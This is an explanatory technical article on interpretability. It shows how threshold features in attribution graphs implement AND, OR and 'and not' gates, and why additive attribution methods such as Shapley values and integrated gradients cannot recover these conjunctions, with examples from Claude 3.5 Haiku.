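# Conjunctive computation in neural networks and how first-order attribution misassigns it

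## Additive explanations, interactions and attribution graphs

Attribution, in research on neural networks, means explaining an output by crediting it to the inputs or internal parts that produced it. Most attribution methods give each input a single number and treat the output as the sum of those numbers. Researchers call such an explanation first-order, or additive, and it fits well wherever the network adds up separate pieces of evidence. But some steps in a network are conjunctions, which produce an outcome only when several inputs are present together, as a logical AND does. Separate numbers for each input cannot represent this dependence on the combination. To find a conjunction, an experimenter has to remove inputs in combination, or use mathematics that assigns numbers to groups of inputs as well as to single ones.

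A medical example is phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder whose main effect is intellectual disability. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, describe it as the joint product of the PKU genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, an amino acid found in most protein. Neither causes the disease without the other. Almost everyone eats the diet and few people carry the genes, so the disease looks entirely genetic in population statistics, even though changing the diet prevents it.

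When a disease requires several causes together, their shares of responsibility can add up to more than 100%. *The causal pie model*, a paper that applies a scheme of the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman to evolutionary biology, repeats his example of the lights in a house. The lights need bulbs, wires, closed switches, a power grid and a power source. Without any one of the five there is no light, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. A rule that forces the shares to total 100% would presumably give each factor a fifth. It would also give a fifth to each of five lamps that together light a room, even though the room would be only a little darker if one of them failed.

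Four first-order methods recur in work on neural networks. Gradient times input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. Leave-one-out ablation removes each input in turn while keeping the others, and measures how much the output falls. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies it by the input's change from its reference value. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is the change in output when an input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be added. For a weighted sum such as 2x + 3y, with zero as the reference, all four methods return 2x and 3y, but they can disagree for functions in which the inputs interact.

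### Interaction, baseline and coalition

Measuring an interaction between two inputs takes four runs: one with both inputs present, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. If f is the output, the interaction is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) applies the same contrast to trials in which patients receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. The contrast can be rearranged as the effect of the first input when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If the two effects are equal, the contrast is zero and one number per input describes the pair completely.

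| Function | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An AND scores +1 because the two inputs together produce an effect that neither produces alone, as in PKU. An OR scores −1 because once one input is present, adding the other changes nothing.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure the output. As Walter and Belo stress, the absence of an interaction on one scale implies its presence on another. Suppose an event occurs in 10% of cases with neither input, 20% with the first, 30% with the second and 60% with both. The first input doubles the rate, the second triples it, and both together multiply it by six, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. On the additive scale, the interaction is 60 − 20 − 30 + 10, or 20 percentage points. Similarly,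 an experimenter studying a language model can record either the logit (the raw score of a candidate next word) or the probability computed from the logits. Inputs whose effects add in the logit will generally interact in the probability, so a reported interaction means little unless the reader knows which of the two was measured.

The contrast also depends on the baseline, the state that stands in for "absent". Suppose a lift has an alarm that sounds above 150 kg, and two passengers weigh 80 kg each. If "absent" means an empty place, the alarm sounds only when both passengers are in the lift, and the contrast is +1. If "absent" means that a 72 kg person takes the place, either original passenger is enough to set off the alarm (152 kg), but two substitutes are not (144 kg), so the contrast for the same lift is −1. In neural networks, the usual baselines are zero, an average activation, or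 the activation on another prompt, and these can also give contrasts of opposite sign.

A coalition is the subset of inputs that an experimenter leaves in place while removing the others. With more than two inputs, the interaction between a pair can depend on which other inputs are in the coalition, since a third input may enable the pair or make it redundant.

### From neurons to features

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write each layer as two additions to this vector. First, the attention heads add information from the current and earlier positions. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each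 of those positions contributes. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds its output, which it computes one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons. One common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

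Attribution graphs rely on the residual stream being additive. Every part of the model adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of all earlier contributions.

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because most respond to many unrelated concepts. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) attributes this to pressure on a model to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. The remedy is dictionary learning, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can perform. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that reconstructs an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, often with 32 times as many directions as the vector has entries. Each direction is called a feature. It is active on few inputs, and a person can often describe what those inputs have in common.

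Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the incoming activation, plus a constant. A nonlinear function turns the pre-activation into the feature's activation, and the feature's contribution to the output is its decoder vector multiplied by that activation.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Jumping Ahead* that when the concept behind a feature is missing, the feature's pre-activation is usually low but not always negative. A ReLU lets the small positive values through as false alarms. Lowering the constant term in the pre-activation removes them but also shrinks the genuine activations. Their alternative, the JumpReLU, gives each feature a positive threshold θ, returning zero for pre-activations below θ and leaving those above it unchanged. With θ = 2, a pre-activation of 1.9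 gives 0 and one of 2.1 gives 2.1, whereas a ReLU would leave both unchanged. The threshold determines whether the feature is active, separately from how strongly, which is how a feature can act as a gate.

The effects of SAE features on a model's behaviour need not add up, even though the SAE's decoder is linear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) test this directly in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. On each prompt, they take the 16 most active features at one point in the model, remove some of them, hold everything else in the activation fixed, and run the later layers on the altered vector. The retained features form the coalition, and the fixed remainder is the baseline. Sixteen features allow 65,536 coalitions, of which they sample 384. Removing two features always subtracts the sum of their contributions from the vector, but the later layers respond nonlinearly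 to the result. Ma and colleagues prove that individual effects would add exactly if the rest of the model were affine (linear plus a constant) over the states they test.

A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a wide layer in which few features are active at once. An SAE feature after an MLP may depend on many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces those neurons with a single layer of features between the MLP's input and output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes input at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

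### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of a model's computation on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., March 2025) introduced the version now in common use at Anthropic. The method first runs the model on the prompt and records its attention patterns and normalization denominators, the factors by which the layers rescale their input. It then freezes both, treating them as constants. Finally, it replaces each MLP's output with a cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction and adds a constant error term for whatever the reconstruction missed.

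The result, which they call a local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt. The error terms do real work in this. Without them, and with attention running freely, the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the evaluation prompts. (The prompts were moderately hard ones, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.)

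The nodes of the graph are the token embeddings (the vectors with which the tokens enter the model), the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge runs from a source node s to a later target node t, and for a source feature its value is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's pre-activation changes per unit of source activation. If the two features sit at the same token position and only the residual stream connects them, the virtual weight is essentially the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues value this form because it separates a part that changes with the prompt, the activation, from a part that the trained weights fix once and for all. A cross-layer feature has several decoder vectors, and the formula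 sums over those that contribute before the target's layer. Where information travels between positions through attention heads, the virtual weight also contains the frozen attention weights, so it is valid for that prompt alone, and the graph leaves out why the heads attended where they did.

Each edge is an input multiplied by the gradient of the target's pre-activation with respect to that input. Hanna and colleagues' software computes all the edges into one target with a single backward pass, the usual procedure for computing derivatives in a network.

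The edges into a target add up to its pre-activation, and the reason is short. The pre-activation is a dot product of the target's encoder vector with the residual stream. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from embeddings, features and error terms, each of which has passed only through constant linear maps, because everything nonlinear on the way is frozen or bridged by a transcoder. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Hence

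h(t) = Σ A(s→t),

with the sum running over all the sources s of the target t. Where the transcoder or the model has constant terms of its own, one more number joins the sum; *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to diffusion models, collects these into an "effective bias" that does not vary with the input.

A complete graph is too big to inspect, since around a hundred features are active at each token position and even short prompts can yield millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune it, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained, and then group similar features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the simplified graph has one path from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball. Both paths have positive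 edges leading to the output "basketball". These edges would be positive whether the paths simply added up or each were useless without the other.

A replacement model can match the original exactly on one prompt and still respond differently when something changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by perturbing features in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the normalized squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. The graphs were better at ranking effects. The influence of one feature on another, computed over all paths in the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This is good support for using a graph to decide which features to test, but weaker support for reading an edge as the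 size of an effect.

Even inside the replacement model, only the target feature's pre-activation is linear in its inputs, because the threshold makes its activation nonlinear. Suppose a feature with threshold 2 receives 1.5 from one source, 0.8 from a second and −0.1 from an error term. Its pre-activation is 2.2, which exceeds the threshold, so its activation is also 2.2. Removing the second source lowers the pre-activation by 0.8, the value of its edge, to 1.4. This is below the threshold, so the activation falls by the full 2.2, to 0.

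Other designs have the same limit in a different form. Some dictionaries keep only the k largest pre-activations (Top-k) instead of applying a fixed threshold, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) states that its edge formula holds given that the target is among the selected features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses ReLU features and guarantees linearity for one step at a time. Over two or more steps, one feature's effect on another may not be linear, because a feature in between can become inactive and pass nothing on.

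## How an activation threshold makes a feature act as an AND gate

If a JumpReLU feature's only inputs on some prompt are two sources with edges of 0.6 each, its pre-activation is 1.2. With a threshold of 1.0, the feature is active, but removing either source lowers the pre-activation to 0.6 and switches the feature off. It needs both inputs, so it behaves as an AND gate. If the threshold is 0.5 instead, either source alone keeps the feature active, so it behaves as an OR gate.

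| Sources present | Pre-activation | Activation, threshold 1.0 | Activation, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An attribution graph describes a single prompt. In the graph for the prompt in the bottom row, the two features have the same incoming edges, pre-activation and activation. Their outgoing edges scale with that activation, so they do not reveal the threshold either. Unless the graph also includes the threshold, a reader cannot tell the AND from the OR.

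Here "OR" describes only whether the feature is active, not how strongly. The interaction contrast for the activations in the table is 1.2 for the high threshold and 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = 0 for the low one, so the low-threshold feature adds up its inputs. If an experimenter records only whether the feature is active, scoring 1 or 0, the contrast becomes +1 for the high threshold and −1 for the low one.

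A threshold can also set how many of its inputs a feature needs. If n sources have equal edges, the feature is active when the number of sources present times the edge size exceeds the threshold. With five edges of 0.4, a threshold of 1.9 requires all five sources, a threshold of 1.1 requires any three, and a threshold of 0.3 requires only one. A feature that needs k of its n sources switches off after losing any n − k + 1 of them, so the three-of-five feature stays active after losing any two sources but not after losing three. When the edges are unequal, there may be no fixed k, because which sources remain also matters.

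*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example where knowing k would help. The paper uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. One prompt described a patient 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea and mildly raised liver enzymes. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt never named the condition. The pregnancy features had by far the strongest edges into the preeclampsia features, the blood pressure features came next, and the other findings contributed more weakly. These edge strengths rank the findings but don't show whether the preeclampsia features would have been active without the headache, or even without the pregnancy.

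### The margin test

The number missing from the graph is the margin, the amount by which the pre-activation exceeds the threshold. For a target feature t with pre-activation h(t) and threshold θ, the margin is

m = h(t) − θ.

Now remove a set S of sources, setting their activations to zero while every other source keeps its own. Because the pre-activation is a sum of edges (plus constants), it falls by exactly the sum of the edges from S. The feature stays active if what remains still exceeds the threshold:

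h(t) − Σ A(s→t) > θ, or equivalently Σ A(s→t) < m,

with the sums running over the sources in S. Two rules follow.

- An edge larger than the margin marks an input that is necessary on its own.
- A set of edges whose sum exceeds the margin marks a jointly necessary set, meaning that the feature cannot lose all of its members at once.

In the opening example, the high threshold leaves a margin of 0.2. Each edge of 0.6 exceeds that margin, so the feature acts as an AND gate and needs both inputs. The low threshold leaves a margin of 0.7, which the two edges exceed together but not individually, so the feature acts as an OR gate and needs only one of them. A conjunction therefore appears as two or more edges that each exceed the margin. If a set of edges exceeds the margin only in total, its members can partly substitute for one another.

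These sums use signed edges. If the margin is 0.1, removing a source with an edge of 0.3 switches the feature off. Removing an inhibitory source with an edge of −0.4 as well keeps the feature on, because the pre-activation then rises by a net 0.1.

A ReLU feature has a threshold of zero, so its margin equals its activation, and a reader can apply the test by comparing each edge with that activation. The feature can still act as an AND gate because a negative encoder bias in the pre-activation acts as a threshold. With two edges of 0.6 and a bias of −1.0, the pre-activation is 0.2 and both inputs are necessary. With a bias of −0.5, it is 0.7 and neither input is necessary. A JumpReLU feature's activation equals its whole pre-activation, so the reader also needs θ to calculate the margin. Under a Top-k rule, the competing features set the effective threshold, which can move when an experimenter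 removes a source that they share.

The open-source library circuit-tracer supports all three kinds. Hanna and colleagues write that it returns the graph's edges as a matrix, and that its interface displays the nodes that most affect a selected feature and those it most affects, the texts on which it is most active, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and other summary statistics. They do not mention thresholds or encoder biases in describing either the matrix or the interface. But the library also returns feature activations, which for ReLU features are the margins. Most of the transcoders that Hanna and colleagues list for the library use ReLU, including those for the Llama and Qwen models. The per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 (2B) use JumpReLU, so a user would have to take each threshold from the transcoder's parameters. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*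 also used ReLU, for simplicity, in its cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small. Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku use JumpReLU features.

The margin test follows from the definitions, so it needs no experimental confirmation within the local replacement model. It holds only in that model, where attention patterns and normalization are frozen, and it covers only direct edges. If a source also feeds a second source of the same target, removing the first source changes both edges, and the target's pre-activation can fall by more than the value of the first source's direct edge. In the original model, removing a source can also change the attention patterns.

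The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* measures how quickly threshold crossings spoil such predictions in a toy transcoder with eight layers of 96 features and no attention. The experiment flipped the sign of one first-layer feature and compared the changes in later pre-activations with those the graph predicted. With normalization frozen, the prediction was exact one layer later, but two layers later the normalized squared error was 0.35. Letting normalization vary raised that error only to 0.37. The post traces the error to the roughly 20 of 96 features per layer that crossed their thresholds. The figures may be quite different in a trained network, but the toy experiment separates the error due to threshold crossings from the error due to normalization, which experiments on real models mix together.

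### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues found features that act as AND gates when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. Because these prompts cover every case, a plot of a feature's activity against a and b describes the feature completely for these sums, much as a truth table describes a logic gate.

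For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph leading to the answer 95 contains several parallel paths. One path computes the last digit. In it, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature labelled _6 + _9, where the underscore stands for any digit, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths compute the approximate size of the answer. For example, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeds one for sums near 92. The "near 92" and "ends in 5" features together lead to 95.

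Ameisen and colleagues call _6 + _9 a lookup-table feature because it corresponds to one entry in the single-digit addition table. It is active only when one operand ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. The researchers at first mistook such a feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because they had looked only at ordinary text, where numbers ending in 5 tended to follow when it was active. They corrected the mistake using operand plots, since a true "sum ends in 5" feature would also be active for 7 + 8.

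The need for these table entries follows from the additive form of the pre-activation. Suppose the first operand contributes u(x) to a feature's pre-activation and the second contributes v(y), so that h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c for some constant c. Then for any two pairs of operands (x, y) and (z, w),

h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y),

because both sides contain the same four contributions and the same constants. If the feature is active on both pairs on the left, each term there exceeds θ and their sum exceeds 2θ. The sum on the right then also exceeds 2θ, so at least one of its two terms must exceed θ. Hence a feature that is active for x + y and for z + w must also be active for x + w or for z + y. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

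A network cannot compute a general "sum = 5" feature in one step from separate information about the two operands. Whatever its weights and threshold, a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which equal 4 and 6. For the same reason, a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or on operands that are 0 or 1. If it is active for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, it must also be active for 0 + 0 or 1 + 1.

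A feature that requires a 6 at the end of the first operand and a 9 at the end of the second satisfies the constraint, because exchanging operands between two such pairs, say 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, gives 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, which still end in 6 and 9. This allows the network to reach the sum in two steps. First, AND gates detect particular combinations of digits, and then a later feature activates if any of the relevant gates is active. The weights between features fit this account. Ameisen and colleagues found that features promoting numbers ending in 5 receive input from 6 + 9 features, 7 + 8 features and similar features.

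The actual _6 + _9 feature may be more complicated than this. Lindsey and colleagues describe it as responding to a 6 and a 9 in either order. If a feature computes its response in one additive step and is active for both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, the parallelogram constraint implies that it must also be active for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. So either the feature is active for at least one of those sums too, or its input already depends on both operands jointly. An earlier feature could combine them. The attention patterns could also differ from one sum to another, so that one operand changes the other's contribution, which the proof assumes doesn't happen.

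### Suppressing the digits

To check the graph against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their original values and measured the effect on later features and on the answer. Suppressing the last-digit feature of either operand shut down the whole last-digit path (the _6 + _9 features, the feature for sums ending in 5, and the one for sums ending in 95) but left the rough-size path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of either operand reduced the activity of the features for approximate sums and did not affect the last-digit path.

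When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. When they suppressed the 9, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 that the same pattern would predict from 6 + 6. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from such patterns. When they suppressed the _6 + _9 features directly, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers.

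Either an AND gate or an OR gate can make the path shut down after the loss of either digit. Flipping a source's sign lowers the target's pre-activation by twice the edge, so it switches the target off whenever the edge exceeds half the margin. In the opening example, flipping one source of the OR gate leaves 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the gate switches off as the AND gate would. Removing the source instead leaves the OR gate active. Ameisen and colleagues use strong interventions because setting features to zero often fails to change the model's answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

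Some of the agreement with the graph is also guaranteed. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next depends on the same fixed weights that produced the edge, so an intervention on the first will nearly always move the second as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues regard the effects further downstream as the real test. The answer changed from 95 to 98, which passes that test and is good evidence that Haiku uses the last-digit path. The evidence that _6 + _9 is a conjunction comes mainly from its activity over all 10,000 sums, which include every combination of last digits.

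Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in text with no explicit addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where Haiku had to predict the end of an observation period. The period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Haiku predicted minute 45. The feature was also active just before the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

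In the citation, suppressing the lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but its indirect effect through later sum features was large enough to change the prediction. When the researchers instead replaced the _6 + _9 features with _9 + _9 features, the prediction moved from 1995 to 1998. The substitution is more informative than suppression alone because damage to almost any part of the mechanism could have produced a wrong year, while a lookup of 9 + 9 should produce a year ending in 8, as Haiku's prediction did.

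### Gates missing from the graph

Some gates require an input to be absent. For example, a feature computes "A and not B" if its threshold is 1.0 and it receives 1.2 from source A and −0.5 from source B when each is active. With A alone, the pre-activation is 1.2, so the feature is active. With both sources, it is 0.7, so the feature is inactive.

Neither prompt's graph shows the whole gate. When B is absent, its activation is zero, so the graph has only the edge from A, and A appears to be all that matters. When B is present, the feature is inactive, and attribution graphs leave out inactive features along with their incoming edges. The inhibition would be visible only if it were too weak to switch the feature off. For example, if B contributed −0.1, the pre-activation would be 1.1 and the graph would include a small negative edge.

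A conjunction that fails because one input is missing does not appear in the graph either. If only one of the two sources in the opening example is present, the AND gate's pre-activation is 0.6, which is 0.4 below its threshold, so the gate is inactive and has no node. A researcher who wants to know why a model failed to draw some conclusion may therefore be looking at a graph that lacks the relevant feature.

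Haiku uses an "and not" gate when it declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. These features appear to be on by default, because they receive input from features that are active in conversations with a user in general. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered correctly. The "can't answer" features are thus active in a conversation *and not* when the model recognizes the subject. An ordinary graph of the Jordan answer would omit the "can't answer" features that were turned off, along with the suppression that turned them off.

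Lindsey and colleagues tested the gate by changing its inhibitory input. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words of uncertainty such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features, which also feed "can't answer", did not produce a refusal on the Jordan prompt. This would happen if the gate's inhibition outweighed the added input. The researchers may also have found only part of the mechanism. They suspect this because many of their interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations.

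The same gate may explain some false answers. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, presumably because Haiku recognized his name. These features normally accompany knowledge of the answer, but here they inhibited the "can't answer" features without it. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "can't answer" features became substantially more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

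The researchers found these silent features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person, and looking at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. They could then add those features to the graph as targets and see the inhibitory edges. This method requires a hypothesis about what to compare, since a large replacement model has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that their shortfall is smaller than the size of a single inhibitory edge. Such a search would find the "and not" gate above, which falls 0.3 short and has an inhibitory edge of −0.5. It would miss a failed conjunction that needs an additional input, because removing an input can't supply the missing one. A pair of prompts can reveal both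 kinds if one prompt contains the missing input or lacks the inhibitor.

Studying the weights directly, without reference to a single prompt, has the same problem. The virtual weight from an inhibitor to its target is negative on every prompt, but it is mixed in with many large weights between features that are never active together and so never affect each other. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues scale each weight by how strongly its two features are active at the same time. An inhibitor that always switches its target off is never active with it, so the filter gives that connection a score of zero too.

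## How first-order attribution divides credit for a conjunction

Even when a conjunction is active and all of its inputs are visible, one number per input may not be enough to recognize it. Three functions of two inputs show why. If each input is 1 when present and 0 when absent, then

- AND is x₁x₂
- OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂
- the average is (x₁ + x₂)/2.

AND, OR and the average of the two inputs all equal 0 when neither input is present and 1 when both are. When only one is present, AND is 0, OR is 1 and the average is 0.5. The table shows the credit each first-order method assigns to the two inputs for the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

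| Method | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Gradient at (1, 1), times input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Gradient at (0, 0), times input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. When both equal t, the derivative with respect to x₁ is t for AND, 1 − t for OR and ½ for the average, and each of these averages to ½ over the path. The Shapley value adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders. The first input added contributes 0 for AND and 1 for OR, and the second contributes 1 for AND and 0 for OR, so each input receives ½ for both functions.

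In all three functions, the total change in the output is 1 and the two inputs are interchangeable. Suppose a method's credits add up to the total change, a property called completeness, and the method gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. It must then return ½ and ½ for each function, so better computation would not separate them.

Every number in the table still correctly measures something. Leave-one-out measures how much the output falls when you remove one input and keep the other. For these functions, which are linear in each input separately, the gradient at (0, 0) measures what an input would add on its own. The Shapley value measures what an input adds on average when the inputs arrive in random order. Integrated gradients measures the part of the output's increase that comes through an input when all inputs grow in proportion. It would be a mistake to read a credit of ½ as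 a prediction that half the output would survive without that input. That is true of the average, but removing the input eliminates the output of AND and leaves the output of OR unchanged.

The leave-one-out credits for AND total 2, although the output changes by only 1. With two inputs, the total credit minus the actual change equals the interaction, which is 2 − 1 = +1 for AND and 0 − 1 = −1 for OR. With more inputs, the excess from one interaction can cancel the shortfall from another. For example, the function x₁x₂ + (x₃ + x₄ − x₃x₄) adds an AND of two inputs to an OR of two others. When all four are present, its output is 2 and its leave-one-out credits are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The plain sum x₁ + x₂ has the same output and credits at that input.

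Integrated gradients can also give zero credit to inputs that are present. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is present. With (0, 0) as the baseline, both inputs got zero credit at (1, 1), just as they did at (0, 0). Exclusive-or can be written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal t, so the derivative with respect to each is 1 − 2t, which averages to zero. The credits therefore don't distinguish an absent input from one whose effect is cancelled by the other input.

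### Sharing out the interaction terms

First-order methods give the same credit for effects that belong to a single input, provided they measure the whole effect from the same baseline. They differ mostly in how they assign credit for the effect of a group. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, make this precise by splitting a function into synergies. The synergy of a group of inputs is what the group adds to the output beyond the contributions of all its smaller subgroups. For two inputs, it is the interaction contrast between the four runs.

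One of their examples is the function a + bx₁² + c sin x₂ + dx₁x₂², with zero as the baseline. The constant a is the output when both inputs are zero. Letting only x₁ vary adds bx₁², and letting only x₂ vary adds c sin x₂. When both vary, the remaining term, dx₁x₂², is the synergy of the pair.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that this is the only complete account of the interactions that meets a few modest conditions. The synergies must add up to the change in the output. A group must receive zero if one of its members never has any effect, or if the group has no effect while all other inputs are at the baseline. The account must also satisfy a weak form of linearity. It is unique only for a given baseline, and they acknowledge that some models may have no baseline that represents absence.

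A first-order method has no separate score for the synergy of a pair, so it has to divide the synergy between the two inputs, count it for both or leave it out. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, show that fourteen methods follow the same formula, in which an input's credit is a weighted sum of independent effects, each due to one input alone, and interaction effects, each due to a group of inputs. The methods differ in the weights.

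Their example is a network that recognizes a study room using the function

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book,

where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects together have an interaction effect of 2. With all of them present, the output is 5.

| Method | Part of the interaction that each member receives | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
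|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | an equal share | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | a share set by its exponent | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | all of it | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Gradient at the baseline | none | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Deng and colleagues describe gradient times input as the method that leaves out interactions. That is correct when the method takes the gradient at the baseline, as in the last row. The usual version takes the gradient at the input, where it would give the same credits here as leave-one-out.

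They also propose principles for a faithful attribution. An input should receive all of its independent effect, an interaction should be credited only to the inputs involved in it, and the shares of an interaction should add up to its full value. The Shapley value and integrated gradients satisfy these principles. Leave-one-out violates the last one because it counts the interaction once for every member. That repeated counting is also why its credit of 2 for the lamp correctly predicts the loss from removing the lamp. A method that divides an interaction's value among the members of a conjunction can't also give each member the full amount that depends on it.

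Deng and colleagues checked their formulas by comparing predicted with actual credits for a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. The average error was 0.8% for integrated gradients, 1.2% for the Shapley value and 2.5% for leave-one-out. The predictions used only independent effects and interactions up to second order. The baseline was the input with random noise added, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy with a distant baseline such as zero. The network used smooth sigmoid units because the switching of ReLU units makes their gradients discontinuous. The algebra is sound, but these error rates may not hold for features with thresholds.

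Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide credit differently when the inputs enter an interaction with different exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the Shapley value gives each input half of the output, whereas integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ the remaining 1/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who use this example, find the unequal split much more equitable, given how the function works.

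But with inputs of 0 and 1, this function has the same truth table as x₁x₂. Both inputs are necessary, yet x₂ receives less than 1% of the credit. Its small share does reflect how little the output responds to small changes in x₂. From (1, 1), lowering x₁ by 1% cuts the output by 63%, while lowering x₂ by 1% cuts it by only 1%. Removing either input cuts it to zero. The Shapley value depends only on runs in which each input is fully present or fully absent, so it doesn't reflect this difference in sensitivity. Integrated gradients also depends on partly present inputs, which may never occur in the data.

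Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that the right rule for dividing synergies depends on the purpose of the explanation. But no rule makes it possible to recover the synergies from the credits. Three inputs have seven possible synergies, one for each non-empty group, and twenty inputs have more than a million. A first-order method reduces these to one credit per input, and many different functions therefore receive the same credits.

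### Unequal edges into a threshold gate

The edges into a feature in an attribution graph rarely have equal weights. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.9 from one source and 0.3 from another. Its pre-activation is 1.2, and removing either source switches it off, because neither reaches the threshold alone. Both sources are necessary, but the edge weights assign 75% of the credit to the larger one and 25% to the smaller.

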